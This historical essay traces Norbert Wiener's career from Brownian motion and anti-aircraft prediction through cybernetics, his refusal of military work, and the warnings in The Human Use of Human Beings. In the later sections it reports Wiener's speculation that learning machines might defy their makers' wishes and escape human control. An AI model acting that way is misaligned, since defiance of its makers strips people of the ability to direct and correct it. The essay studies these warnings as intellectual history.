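# Norbert Wiener's professional isolation after 1950 and the reception of his warnings about machines

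## Norbert Wiener, cybernetics and the question of his reception

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From the late 1940s until his death, he warned that automatic machines could escape effective human control. He later extended this warning to learning machines, by which he meant machines that change how they play or decide based on their past results. During the same years, he refused military work and broke with some of his closest collaborators. The FBI watched him, and the press made him famous as a kind of prophet. It is an open question how much the scientists who set his warnings aside were responding to his arguments and how much to him personally.

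### Mathematics before 1940

Wiener earned a Harvard doctorate in philosophy in 1913, at eighteen, then turned to mathematics, partly under the influence of G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. He joined MIT in 1919. Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, ranks Wiener's theory of Brownian motion as his most original work. Brownian motion is the jittery movement of a small particle suspended in a fluid. Einstein and others had studied where such a particle is likely to be at a given time, and Wiener found a way to assign probabilities to its entire path. In his model, the displacement between times t and u follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance u − t, whatever the particle did before. He proved that a random path is, with probability 1, too jagged to have a velocity at every point.

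Wiener then worked on harmonic analysis, which breaks functions and signals into their component frequencies, and in 1933 he shared the American Mathematical Society's Bôcher Prize. Segal judged that by the late 1930s Wiener was close to first in the world in a major part of mathematical analysis, and that he never returned to mathematics with the same intensity after the war. Much of his scientific authority in the debates of the 1950s therefore came from earlier work in a different field.

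### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, and offered his services. He spent the next few years working on anti-aircraft fire with the engineer Julian Bigelow. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) explains that a shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner had to aim at the place where the plane would be. Extending the plane's present course in a straight line failed as soon as the pilot began to dodge.

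A pilot can dodge only within limits, however. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) pointed out that too sudden a turn knocks the pilot unconscious and may tear the plane apart, that the controls take time to act, and that a frightened man tends to fall back on his training. He and Bigelow therefore treated the flight path as a time series, a sequence of measurements whose statistical patterns can be learned. If x(t) is the plane's position at time t, and p(t) is a forecast of its position a seconds later, computed only from positions up to time t, they looked for the forecasting method that minimizes the average of [x(t + a) − p(t)]². Once the statistics of the path are known, the calculus of variations gives an explicit formula for the best method.

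The statistics mattered because no single design was best for every kind of path. Early predictors that followed smooth curves very closely oscillated at the slightest roughness, while those that coped with rough curves did worse on smooth ones.

The predictor failed as a weapon. Galison says that Wiener never got it to work more than a couple of seconds ahead, although the officials who saw it found even that uncanny. Wiener said more gently that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special apparatus, but that the government used the same principles to smooth data. By the end of the war, communication engineers in the United States and Britain were familiar with his mathematics of prediction and filtering.

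### Feedback

The project also gave Wiener the idea that, for the purposes of the calculation, a pilot correcting his course and a gunner correcting his aim both behave like self-correcting machines.

A household thermostat is a simple machine of that type. It compares the room's temperature with the one someone has set, and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Feedback is this use of information about the result of an action to correct the next action. But if the thermometer responds late, the furnace runs past the target and then stays off too long, and the room swings between hot and cold. Engineers call such swings hunting. Wiener's example was a badly designed ship's steering engine, in which the swings can grow until the mechanism breaks down.

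The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, credited Bigelow with the further insight that the physical form of the signal, such as a voltage, a length or a nerve impulse, does not matter so long as it carries the outcome of the last act back to the machine or organism. On that view, a person picking up a pencil is doing what the thermostat does. The nervous system continuously receives information about how far the hand still has to go, and the movement reduces that distance.

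Wiener and Bigelow saw that this account was testable. If voluntary movement depends on feedback, some patients should show the human equivalent of hunting. They asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist then at Harvard Medical School, whether he knew of a condition in which a patient reaching for an object overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) then defined purposeful behavior as behavior that an observer may interpret as directed to the attainment of a goal. The definition does not mention a mind, so it applies equally to a homing torpedo and a person.

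### The 1948 book

Wiener and his colleagues chose the name cybernetics in 1947, from the Greek word for steersman. He wrote *Cybernetics* in Mexico for a Paris publisher, and it appeared in 1948 with the subtitle *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*. Its main claim is that one body of theory, built on messages, feedback and statistics, covers control and communication in both animals and machines.

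Some of the support came from physiology. Wiener and Rosenblueth had studied clonus (the rhythmic contraction of a loaded muscle after a tap) in cats. Using the methods engineers use to calculate hunting in control systems, they predicted about 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates generally fell between 12 and 17, with extremes of 7 and 30. Wiener called the agreement excellent under the circumstances, but held the results back for further experiments.

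Other support came from the new electronic computers. Wiener compared a nerve cell's firing or not firing to the choice between 0 and 1 in a binary digit. He proposed the same kind of choice, between two equally probable alternatives, as the unit of information, and noted that Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had reached the idea at about the same time. Shannon's mathematical theory of how much information a channel can carry became information theory, which many people in the 1950s confused with cybernetics.

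Wiener argued in the book that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic factory, with photoelectric cells and thermometers for senses and motors for muscles. In a closing note, quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011), he described a chess-playing machine that might be "as good a player as the vast majority of the human race". He was far more cautious about society than about machines. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to apply cybernetics to social and economic problems, but he declined because social statistics cover periods too short and too changeable for his methods. He also discussed the social dangers of automation in his introduction, which he ended with "a very slight hope" that the good would outweigh the harm.

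In a later assessment, Segal values cybernetics for its breadth and its usefulness as a guide to experiment, but does not credit it with any difficult technical accomplishment. Scientists could therefore admire Wiener's mathematics and still doubt that cybernetics gave him special authority on the future of machines.

### The Macy conferences

Wiener developed cybernetics with others. In 1942 Rosenblueth presented the ideas later published in the 1943 paper at a New York meeting sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation, a medical charity, with McCulloch in the audience. In the winter of 1943–44 Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann brought together engineers, physiologists and mathematicians at Princeton. McCulloch then chaired the Macy conferences, ten meetings on feedback in biological and social systems held between 1946 and 1953.

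Von Neumann, Rosenblueth, Bigelow, Bateson and Mead belonged to the group. So did Walter Pitts, a young logician who had published a mathematical model of nerve cells with McCulloch in 1943 and had come to MIT that autumn to work with Wiener. Jerome Lettvin, a physician and close friend of Pitts, had introduced him to Wiener. Wiener later helped arrange for McCulloch to join Pitts and Lettvin at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. These three men, the physiologist Patrick Wall and their associates made up McCulloch's circle. Wiener broke with them in the early 1950s.

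McCulloch recalled that the first five meetings were "intolerable", that some participants left in tears and never returned, and that Wiener had to plead in a loud voice to finish his sentence. He also recalled that Wiener rarely had time to attend after *Cybernetics* came out. If McCulloch's memory is right, Wiener began to drift away from the group before the quarrel, because of a lack of time rather than any rejection.

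### Wiener's position from 1948 to 1950

Both McCulloch and Wiener badly underestimated how many people would buy *Cybernetics*. It sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, according to Karl Stephan's review of Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015). American Heritage's *The Geeks Have a Word for It* includes the joke that millions bought the book and dozens finished it. The equations begin in earnest around page 60, and Kline suspects that many buyers never read the book.

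The press liked Wiener. *Time* reviewed *Cybernetics* in December 1948 and ran a cover story on computers, "The Thinking Machine", on 23 January 1950. According to History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III*, the cover showed a Harvard computer as a naval officer over the caption "Can Man Build a Superman?" Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that in three years Wiener had gone from a "longhair" with a new word to a prophet to whom "shorthaired, hardheaded businessmen" listened. The article covered a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, where Wiener, the guest of honor, warned that automatic factories might arrive too quickly.

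His professional position was strong as well. He held his chair at MIT, and he and Rosenblueth planned to work together for six months of every year for five years, alternating between Mexico and MIT. The plan was under negotiation with the Rockefeller Foundation in 1947. Von Neumann reviewed *Cybernetics* for Physics Today (1949). Cybernetics already had critics, and in its 1950 cover story Time reported that Wiener's admirers explained away the "bickering" over it as normal in a lively field.

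Wiener was not isolated in 1950, then, and describing him as isolated in later years needs qualification. He stayed at MIT, published a warning about learning machines in *Science* in 1960, and received the National Medal of Science in 1964. Some of his distance from other scientists was his own choice. For instance, he resigned from the National Academy of Sciences to protect his independence.

### Standing and merits

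In a 1989 introduction to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's popular book of 1950, the physicist turned historian Steve Heims writes that Wiener found an audience among the educated public, but that most of his scientific colleagues considered him "an eccentric at best" outside strictly mathematical work. Heims says that Wiener's views, and especially his open refusal of military research, offended or embarrassed them. Heims is sympathetic to Wiener, and his judgement in that passage is general and names none of the colleagues. It also does not distinguish between dislike of Wiener's opinions, dislike of his conduct and a low estimate of his judgement.

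Personal standing means what others thought of Wiener apart from the argument he was making. It includes his scientific authority, his place in professional networks and his public image, which could change independently. Around 1950, his public image was rising while he was already spending less time with the Macy group. Discounting a warning means giving it less weight than its content would earn if someone else had said it. This can be sensible, since a reader who cannot check an argument has some reason to look at the author's record.

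An objection to the warning on its merits addresses what it says and would apply equally to any author. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, raised this kind of objection to the 1943 paper in 1950. He argued that its definition of purpose was so broad that it covered almost anything, even a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Wiener and a colleague replied that even a crooked roulette wheel could count as purposeful, but that a guided missile, unlike the wheel, is active.

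Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish critics who dismissed Wiener's warnings because of who he was from those who disagreed with the warnings themselves. The first is the reasons critics gave, though few scientists would write that they ignored an argument because they disliked its author. The second is the order of events, which is harder to disguise. A quarrel of the early 1950s cannot explain doubts that *Time* reported in January 1950. The third is how people of different standing fared when they said the same thing. In a small example from Heims, Einstein, who admired Wiener's attitude toward the military, met with similar condescension as a man unschooled in politics. If even Einstein's reputation gave no protection, the unpopularity of the position may explain more than any weakness in Wiener's standing. But this example concerns military work, so it does not establish how scientists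 treated warnings about machines.

Fame complicates all of these tests because it can lead people to take a warning more seriously or less seriously. The managers at the Manhattan dinner may have listened to Wiener because he was famous.

Eight episodes put his standing or his warnings at stake:

- **1947:** Wiener publicly refuses to share his work with the military.
- **1950:** *The Human Use of Human Beings* takes his warnings to general readers.
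- **1951–1952:** He breaks with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin.
- **1950s:** Cybernetics becomes a fad, with many uses that Wiener disliked.
- **1950s to 1964:** The FBI keeps a file on him, and Soviet scientists embrace cybernetics after an early official rejection.
- **1955–1956:** The founders of artificial intelligence set up their field under a different name.
- **1960:** Wiener and Arthur Samuel, the author of a checkers program that learned, disagree in *Science*.
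- **1964:** *God and Golem, Inc.*, his last book on machines, appears in the year of his death.

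## Wiener's refusal of military work and what it cost him

For most of the Second World War, Wiener had no moral objection to military research, but the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 changed his view. He had not helped build the bomb, but he knew the project existed. In his memoir *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), he wrote that the news startled but did not surprise him, and that he had been hoping something in the bomb would fail at the last minute.

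Wiener was glad that the war with Japan had ended without an invasion, but he worried about the future. Great wars had needed the sustained effort of millions of people, but with the atomic bomb a few thousand could threaten to kill millions at little immediate risk to themselves. He did not believe that the United States could keep its secret for long, since every rival now had a reason to build a bomb and knew that it would work. He also suspected the motives of the people in charge, who had spent billions of dollars and would have to justify the expense to Congress. He sensed "the desires of the gadgeteer to see the wheels go round" behind the decision to use the bomb.

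Wiener then asked himself the same questions about his own work. He feared that the automatic factory could cause mass unemployment, and for a time he considered keeping his ideas secret. He decided to publicize the dangers instead, because other people would soon reach the same ideas and might pay less attention to the risks. He first approached two trade union officials, who were friendly but would not pass his ideas on to their members.

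### "A Scientist Rebels"

A research scientist working on controlled missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper that Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body. The historian Triclot, in *Norbert Wiener’s politics and the history of cybernetics*, identifies the man as an engineer at Boeing. Wiener refused the request, and the Atlantic Monthly published his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

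The government owned the paper, so Wiener could not withhold it. He refused only his own help and told the engineer to apply to the government for a copy. Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, he wrote, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it clear that doing so was no longer necessarily innocent. In his view, the scientists who built the bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and gave no protection to civilians at home. He therefore did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

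Wiener also attacked military secrecy in the letter. Wartime rules had restricted discussion even among scientists on the same project, and he thought keeping such rules in peacetime would eventually kill science. He admitted that censoring his own ideas might seem arbitrary, but he would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

Parts of Wiener's argument were open to objection. A missile can be aimed at a bomber as well as at a city, and his own wartime project had been a defense against aircraft. His refusal was also largely symbolic, as he conceded, because the engineer could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. In *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist paper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honorable but said that people with lower moral standards and more consistent logic had attacked it successfully. He also thought it was of limited use, a criticism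 that would apply to any scientist who acted alone, whatever his reputation.

Other American scientists also opposed the arms race in 1947. The Atlantic's editor introduced the letter by describing Wiener's indignation as typical of many of them. Triclot points out that Wiener's later articles against the arms race agreed at their core with the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the atomic bomb project. Wiener stood apart because he made a public promise about his own future work. He had sent the letter to the magazine at the suggestion of a colleague with a flair for journalism. He later wrote that he might have hesitated if he had seen how deeply he was committing himself, while the colleague was committing himself to nothing.

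Wiener's memoir is unreliable on the dates. He placed the engineer's request in a series of events that began in the fall of 1944, and he described Hiroshima only after that. But his letter of refusal cites Hiroshima as a reason, so the bombing must have come first.

### The Harvard symposium

Wiener had to act on his promise almost at once. He had agreed to speak at two meetings, one on applied mathematics at Princeton and one on high-speed computers at Harvard. At Princeton he spoke about prediction theory, although he knew that the military could eventually use it. Wiener says he counted on the talk's abstractness and his colleagues' inertia to prevent any immediate military use.

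An offer from California forced him to be stricter about refusing military work. A former MIT colleague had proposed him, without asking, as the head of a computing project there or as a consultant to it. The National Bureau of Standards was to run the project, but Wiener expected the armed services to take up all its capacity for years. The job also meant secrecy, administrative work and a police examination of his opinions. He declined, though the FBI later took an interest in his opinions anyway. After declining, he felt he could not speak at the Harvard meeting either, because the Navy was co-sponsoring it.

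About two weeks before the meeting, Wiener asked Howard Aiken, the director of Harvard's Computation Laboratory, to release him from speaking. Wiener understood that there was time to take his name off the list of speakers. Instead, Aiken crossed it out on the printed programs, which went to the participants and the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether this had anything to do with the Atlantic letter, and he said it had. When they went to Aiken, Aiken assumed that Wiener was plotting to discredit him and turn the meeting into a scandal.

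Wiener wrote this account about nine years later, and the records from 1947 are consistent with it but do not confirm the crossed-out name. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947), a report signed with the initials of the MIT engineer Samuel Caldwell, does not list Wiener in its program or among the people who registered. Journalists from Time, Newsweek and the New York Herald Tribune registered, so reporters who could have asked about him were present. The Harvard Crimson's *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory* mentions that illness kept two speakers away on the first day, but does not mention Wiener.

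The symposium, held from 7 to 10 January 1947, brought together 336 representatives of universities, industry and government. Alan Turing came from England, and Shannon, Bigelow and Jay Forrester, who was building a computer at MIT, also attended. According to History of Information, Caldwell proposed at the meeting the organization that became the Association for Computing Machinery, now one of the main professional societies in computing. A second symposium in September 1949 drew more than 600 people to see Harvard's newest computer, which was also for the Navy, as the Crimson reported in *Harvard Unveils Mark III Calculator*.

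But von Neumann did not register in 1947 either. He did not need to attend to influence computer design, because he was building his own machine, and two colleagues from that project, Bigelow and Herman Goldstine, attended.

### Who paid for American computing

A scientist who refused military money in 1947 gave up most of the money available for building computers. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) estimates that the government provided roughly three-quarters of the computer field's funding between 1945 and 1960. By 1950 it was investing $15 million to $20 million a year, mainly for Cold War defense. Moving to private industry did not end the dependence on government money, since federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s.

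The 1947 symposium report ends with a list of computers that the government owned or was helping to pay for. The editors also listed the projects that the government was not aiding and named only three, at Eastman Kodak, the University of California in Berkeley and Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946 to continue scientists' wartime work on military problems, was one of the main sponsors. It supported mathematics, conferences and publications as well as machines. With the Army and the Atomic Energy Commission, it provided most of the money for von Neumann's computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, according to the Institute's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*. The Institute contributed staff, housing and some funds. RCA and IBM were involved but gave no money.

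Harvard's Mark II, which the Navy paid for, cost about $400,000. At MIT, Forrester's Whirlwind computer began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator, which was planned to take two years and cost $875,000. His estimate for the computer alone rose to $1.9 million in March 1946 and almost $3 million by 1947. The symposium report lists Whirlwind's purpose as a large simulator for guided missiles, the kind of weapon Wiener had just refused to help with.

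By 1949 Whirlwind was using nearly 65 percent of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics. The Office planned to cut Whirlwind's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951, but the Air Force stepped in because it wanted a computer for air defense. Whirlwind led to SAGE, a computer system for defending the country against enemy bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory oversaw its construction. RAND, a research organization that worked only for the Air Force until 1956, trained hundreds of programmers while working on SAGE. It also developed its own computer, the Johnniac, based on von Neumann's design.

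### What Wiener gave up and what he kept

Wiener described only two definite losses, the talk at Harvard and the job in California. The project he turned down may have led to SWAC, a computer that the Bureau of Standards later built for the Navy on the West Coast, although he did not name the machine. His promise also ruled out positions like those von Neumann later held, as an adviser to the Air Force and a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, but there is no sign that anyone had offered Wiener such a position.

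Wiener's academic life went on much as before. He remained a professor at MIT until 1960, when he became Institute Professor Emeritus. He also stayed in the Research Laboratory of Electronics, which was funded largely by contracts from the armed services. The physicist Freeman Dyson writes in The New York Review of Books that after Hiroshima Wiener decided to have nothing to do with government or industry. In practice Wiener was less strict. He would not work on weapons himself, but he worked alongside people whose salaries came from the military, and he lectured to managers about automatic factories.

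The Rockefeller Foundation, an important patron of science, was a private alternative to military money, and in 1947 it was considering his plan with Rosenblueth. The refusal does not seem to have harmed his relations with the Foundation. In March of that year, two months after the Atlantic letter, its director of natural sciences, Warren Weaver, wrote to ask his opinion of using a computer to translate languages, as History of Information recounts. In the surviving letters between Weaver and Wiener (1947), Wiener replied that mechanizing language seemed "very premature", except for such things as reading devices for the blind.

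He was also still welcome at Harvard. In March 1949 he opened a conference there on mathematical models in the social sciences with a lecture on the nature of information, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Wiener Keynotes Math Conference*. Von Neumann was among the other speakers.

The refusal also brought Wiener a wide audience. Dyson writes that the Atlantic article immediately made him as famous at fifty-two as he had been as a child prodigy.

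### The contrast with von Neumann

Like Wiener, John von Neumann was a leading mathematician who had worked on military problems and was interested in computers and the brain, but after the war he accepted military money and Wiener did not. Steve Heims made this contrast the subject of a double biography, *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980). He presented Wiener as the scientist who took moral responsibility for his work, and von Neumann as the one who used his talents to serve the powerful. Heims also looked for the roots of their politics in their mathematics. According to Andersen's *Their contrasting selves on opposite sides*, he connected von Neumann's search for certainty through axioms with his liking for bureaucratic power.

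Andersen highly recommended Heims's book, but objected that Wiener and von Neumann were similar in many ways. Other reviewers were harsher. McCarthy (1980), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained that Heims used loaded adjectives and often assumed what he had set out to prove. The physicist Rudolf Peierls thought Heims was biased in his treatment of von Neumann, although Peierls strongly disagreed with many of von Neumann's views. In a 1982 exchange with Peierls in The New York Review of Books, Heims answered that von Neumann deserved the same scrutiny as any other influential political figure.

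Dyson objected that Heims had turned two complicated lives into a struggle between black and white. He pointed to a long, friendly letter of November 1946 in which von Neumann discussed how to study the brain and pressed Wiener for his reaction. Dyson argued that both men saw a deeper understanding of biology as the ultimate goal of their work on computing and information. Wiener had even recommended Bigelow to von Neumann, who made Bigelow chief engineer of the Princeton computer.

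This is good evidence against the idea that they were natural enemies. But the letter and the recommendation both date from 1946, before Wiener's public refusal, so neither shows how the friendship fared afterwards. Dyson says the two men kept their respect for each other but saw little of each other once they had parted ways over government money, whereas McCarthy says they met often in the late 1940s. Dyson's account supports Heims on the main point for Wiener's career, which is that the two men parted ways because one accepted government support and the other refused it.

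Besides money, Wiener and von Neumann differed in temperament. McCarthy attributed much of von Neumann's popularity to his willingness to listen to other scientists and solve their problems. Stories about Wiener often described his constant need to hear that his mathematics was outstanding. Even if Wiener had accepted military contracts, engineers might well have preferred to work with von Neumann.

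### Had Wiener already left machine building?

Von Neumann influenced computer builders largely through a working machine. The Institute made the machine's design freely available, and laboratories around the world copied or adapted it, as the Computer History Museum's *Invention and Influence* describes. Los Alamos, where scientists designed nuclear weapons, built one of these computers.

Wiener had nothing comparable, and he had begun to move away from machine building before he refused military work. In 1940 he wrote a memorandum on why future computers should be digital, but he spent the next years on anti-aircraft prediction and then turned increasingly to physiology with Rosenblueth. Bigelow left for Princeton in 1946. Wiener admitted that he would probably have turned down the California job anyway, because he did not see himself as an administrator.

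Triclot gives more weight to the refusal. He argues that Wiener chose to leave computer science because most of its money came from the military, and took up the design of artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people as more humane research. The two explanations are compatible. Wiener was already moving away from computer work in 1946, and his promise then made it very hard for him to return, since almost every large computer project in the country had government support.

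Staying might not have given Wiener much influence over later work on machine intelligence. Von Neumann had funding and a computer, yet McCarthy noted that he seemed to think of digital computers mainly as tools for numerical calculation. McCarthy thought that the fruitful approach to artificial intelligence came from Turing's proposal to program ordinary computers to do intellectual tasks, and that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had pursued it.

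The refusal probably reduced Wiener's contact with computer designers, many of whom met at military-funded conferences and laboratories. That would have made his warnings easier for them to ignore. But Aiken is the only computer builder known to have turned against him over the refusal, and his grievance was the embarrassment at the symposium, not anything Wiener had said about machines.

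## The Human Use of Human Beings and its first readers

Wiener's public refusal in 1947 was about weapons, but by 1949 he was turning down civilian industry as well. A leading American corporation had asked him whether it should start making servomechanisms, devices that control a machine's movements by feedback. Wiener expected them to cause mass unemployment, so he refused to advise the company and offered his ideas to a trade union instead.

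### The letter to Walter Reuther

Wiener explained his decision in a letter of 13 August 1949 to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. He also described the machine he would have advised the company to build, a small, cheap version of the automatic control system he had described in *Cybernetics*. Skilled people would have to program it for each industrial purpose, a job that engineers then called "taping", but manufacturers could mass-produce the machine itself. Wiener had no doubt that it would lead to factories without employees. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the armed forces and industry rushed to replace them with machines, large-scale unemployment might follow within two years.

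Wiener suggested that the union either build the machines before the corporations did and use the profits to benefit workers, or try to suppress the idea completely. He promised to support either policy and asked for nothing in return. Keeping quiet still seemed useless to him. If the union was not interested, he would have to look for an honest employer, but he knew of none that was also strong enough to keep control of the results.

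Wiener began the letter by explaining who he was, not assuming that a union leader would have heard of him. He did not blame the unions for ignoring his earlier approaches, and he hoped that their newer leaders could think beyond shop-floor issues. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, the joint planning he wanted never took place, and he came away frustrated, suspecting that labor leaders had a limited view of what automation would bring. He blamed this limited view for the failure and did not suggest that the unions distrusted him.

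### The article The New York Times did not print

In the same year The New York Times invited Wiener to describe "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". As Markoff recounts in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (2013), the paper's Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft and asked for a new one. In August another editor asked Wiener to resend the first draft so that the paper could combine the two. Wiener, who was traveling in Mexico and had left his copy in his office at MIT, replied that it would be best to abandon the article. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012, and the Times printed excerpts the following May.

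Wiener ended the project himself; no editor suppressed his warning. The Times had sought him out, and the editor who wanted the first draft back told him that he had probably lost some of his best material in rewriting it.

In *The Machine Age*, Wiener compared arithmetic done on paper, with an abacus, with a desk calculator and with an electronic computer. A person working on paper follows rigid rules from memory, and a person using an abacus follows the same rules by moving beads. The desk calculator takes over many of the rules, and the electronic computer differs from it only in speed and complexity. Wiener did not think any of these devices replaced "true thought", since the work was routine even when people did it. But much paid work is routine, and he concluded that, roughly speaking, a machine can do anything that people can do in a clear and intelligible way.

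Wiener then predicted that if factory owners went on valuing people as they did, the new machines would bring an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". He also predicted that machines would do what people asked of them, which might not be what people ought to have asked. His example was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener added that if people built machines that learned, every degree of independence they gave the machines would be "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

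### Competition with slave labor

Houghton Mifflin published *The Human Use of Human Beings* on 21 August 1950, and Wiener developed these warnings in it at length. He began his economic argument with the first industrial revolution, in which machines had replaced human muscle. A laborer with a pick and shovel could now do little more than tidy up after a bulldozer. Wiener thought computers would replace routine human judgment in the same way. He thought office workers were as exposed as factory workers, because a machine could take over most of a company's accounts and filing. Small shops and garages were safer, since their work was too varied or too small in scale to justify the cost of a machine.

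Wiener argued that computers would become cheap enough for factories to use. The largest ones cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but nearly every one was a new design, and much of the money went into designing it. He thought a standard model, made in batches of ten or twenty, would cost tens of thousands, and a smaller machine, good enough to run a factory, might cost only a few thousand. Because each computer contained many copies of the same parts, manufacturers could mass-produce the parts even if they built only a few dozen machines.

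Wiener then argued that an automatic machine, whether or not it has feelings, is the exact economic equivalent of a slave. Its owner buys and maintains it but pays it no wages. Workers who compete with it must accept the economic conditions of slave labor, and he expected this to cause so much unemployment that the depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke". He did not trust business to prevent this, because an industrialist could make a quick profit and get out before the crash, as Wiener believed lumber and mining companies had done.

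The weakest step is the last, from lost jobs to lasting mass unemployment. Workers who lose one kind of job may find another, and Wiener said little about where new demand for labor might come from. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* credits him with foreseeing real losses. More than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to automation in its first wave. But it also finds that automation had a much weaker effect on long-run unemployment across the whole economy. Wiener admitted that the timing was largely an economic matter, on which he was not an expert.

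### Decisions left to machines

Wiener's second warning was about a higher kind of judgment, and he approached it through chess. He had proposed a program that would examine every possibility two moves ahead, score the resulting positions by some simple method, and choose the move that led to the best one. Shannon had suggested a better version that would score positions more carefully and would search further when a position was unstable, for instance when an important piece was under attack.

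Chess mattered to Wiener because Shannon had also suggested that a chess-playing machine might be a first step toward one that evaluated military situations and chose the best move. Wiener considered this an imminent danger. He wrote that a machine that makes decisions but cannot learn is completely literal-minded, like the monkey's paw, and that people should not let it decide anything for them until they had examined how it worked and knew they could accept the principles behind its choices. He compared a learning machine to the djinnee in the bottle, because it would have no obligation to decide as its makers would have. He put much more emphasis on learning machines in 1960.

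Wiener believed that in both cases people would remain responsible for the result, even if they tried to hand the responsibility to the machine. He thought Americans were especially likely to try, because they had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", his term for knowing which purposes to pursue. He told a story about a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano but turned out to be interested only in its mechanism, not the music.

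Wiener extended the point to government offices, armies and corporations, which can use people as cogs. He thought it mattered little that the parts of such a machine were flesh and blood. He ended the chapter by warning that the hour was very late, a phrase that Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, traces to the medieval poet Bernard of Cluny.

### Machines as a means of control

The third warning came partly from a review of *Cybernetics* by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, which appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Wiener quoted it at length. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would gather information on production, markets and public opinion and predict what was likely to happen. He treated politics as a game in von Neumann's mathematical sense, with the state as the best-informed player. Such a state could offer everyone else a choice between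 ruin and planned cooperation, without needing violence.

Dubarle also saw that this might not work, because the rules of human affairs are incomplete and change as people react to what has just happened. He pointed to the failure of the Gallup Poll in the American election of 1948. He thought the predictions could be stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses or if people were willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state in which average happiness depended on deliberate injustice.

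Wiener called the review very penetrating, but he did not think the governing machine could take power by itself, because it was far too crude to show a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposeful behavior. He thought the danger was that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Politicians might even govern without the machines, by methods just as mechanical. Wiener believed that the American and Soviet governments were already doing something like this by applying game theory, or techniques resembling it, to the Cold War.

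In the 1954 edition, Wiener still saw the danger in how people used machines, not in the machines themselves. This fits his remark in the 1949 essay that people who gain great power are more likely to use it stupidly than intelligently, but it fits less easily with his fear, in the same essay, that learning machines might defy human wishes. The two views are compatible if he was worried about the misuse of existing machines and the defiance of machines that nobody had yet built. He seems to have meant this, because he said only that the weakness of machines had saved people from domination "so far".

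### What machines could not yet do

Wiener thought the machines' weakness was that they could not take account of the great variety of human behavior, so they could dominate only a society that had lost nearly all its individual differences. He did not call this limit permanent. He considered perfect chess hopeless in practice, because a game lasts about fifty moves and the number of combinations grows roughly geometrically with each one. But he accepted Shannon's guess that a machine might play like a strong amateur or even a master, in a stiff and uninteresting style.

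Wiener thought it was too early to design a chess machine that learned from its past games, but he did not expect to wait very long for one. He believed that engineers had solved the problem of giving factory machines senses but still had to invent some of the devices that would do the work of the human hand. He was thus cautious about existing machines but fairly bold about what would soon be possible, and a critic could not fairly say he believed the computers of 1950 were about to rebel.

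### The 1950 and 1954 editions

A second edition appeared in 1954. David Auerbach calls it heavily revised in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (2017). Heims compared the two editions in his 1989 introduction and found a change of purpose. In 1950 Wiener wrote that he wished to devote the book to a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". He meant organizations in which all orders come from above and no messages go back up, an ideal he attributed to many fascists, "Strong Men in Business" and people in government. In the 1954 preface he presented the book as a study of how the ideas of the physicist Willard Gibbs had changed science and attitudes to life. Gibbs had helped bring statistics into physics, replacing a universe in which the past fixes the whole future with one in which some outcomes are only more probable than others.

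The largest political cut was to the closing pages of the first edition, where Wiener accused American leaders of copying Soviet propaganda methods without a faith of their own to back them. He compared the FBI, "in its new role of political censor", with the GPU, the Soviet secret police, and called loyalty oaths for teachers and the investigations by congressional committees a new inquisition. He condemned the Communists' ruthless techniques but respected their insistence on the dignity and rights of workers. Heims found these criticisms of America largely missing from the later ending, apart from a short, pointed reference to McCarthyism.

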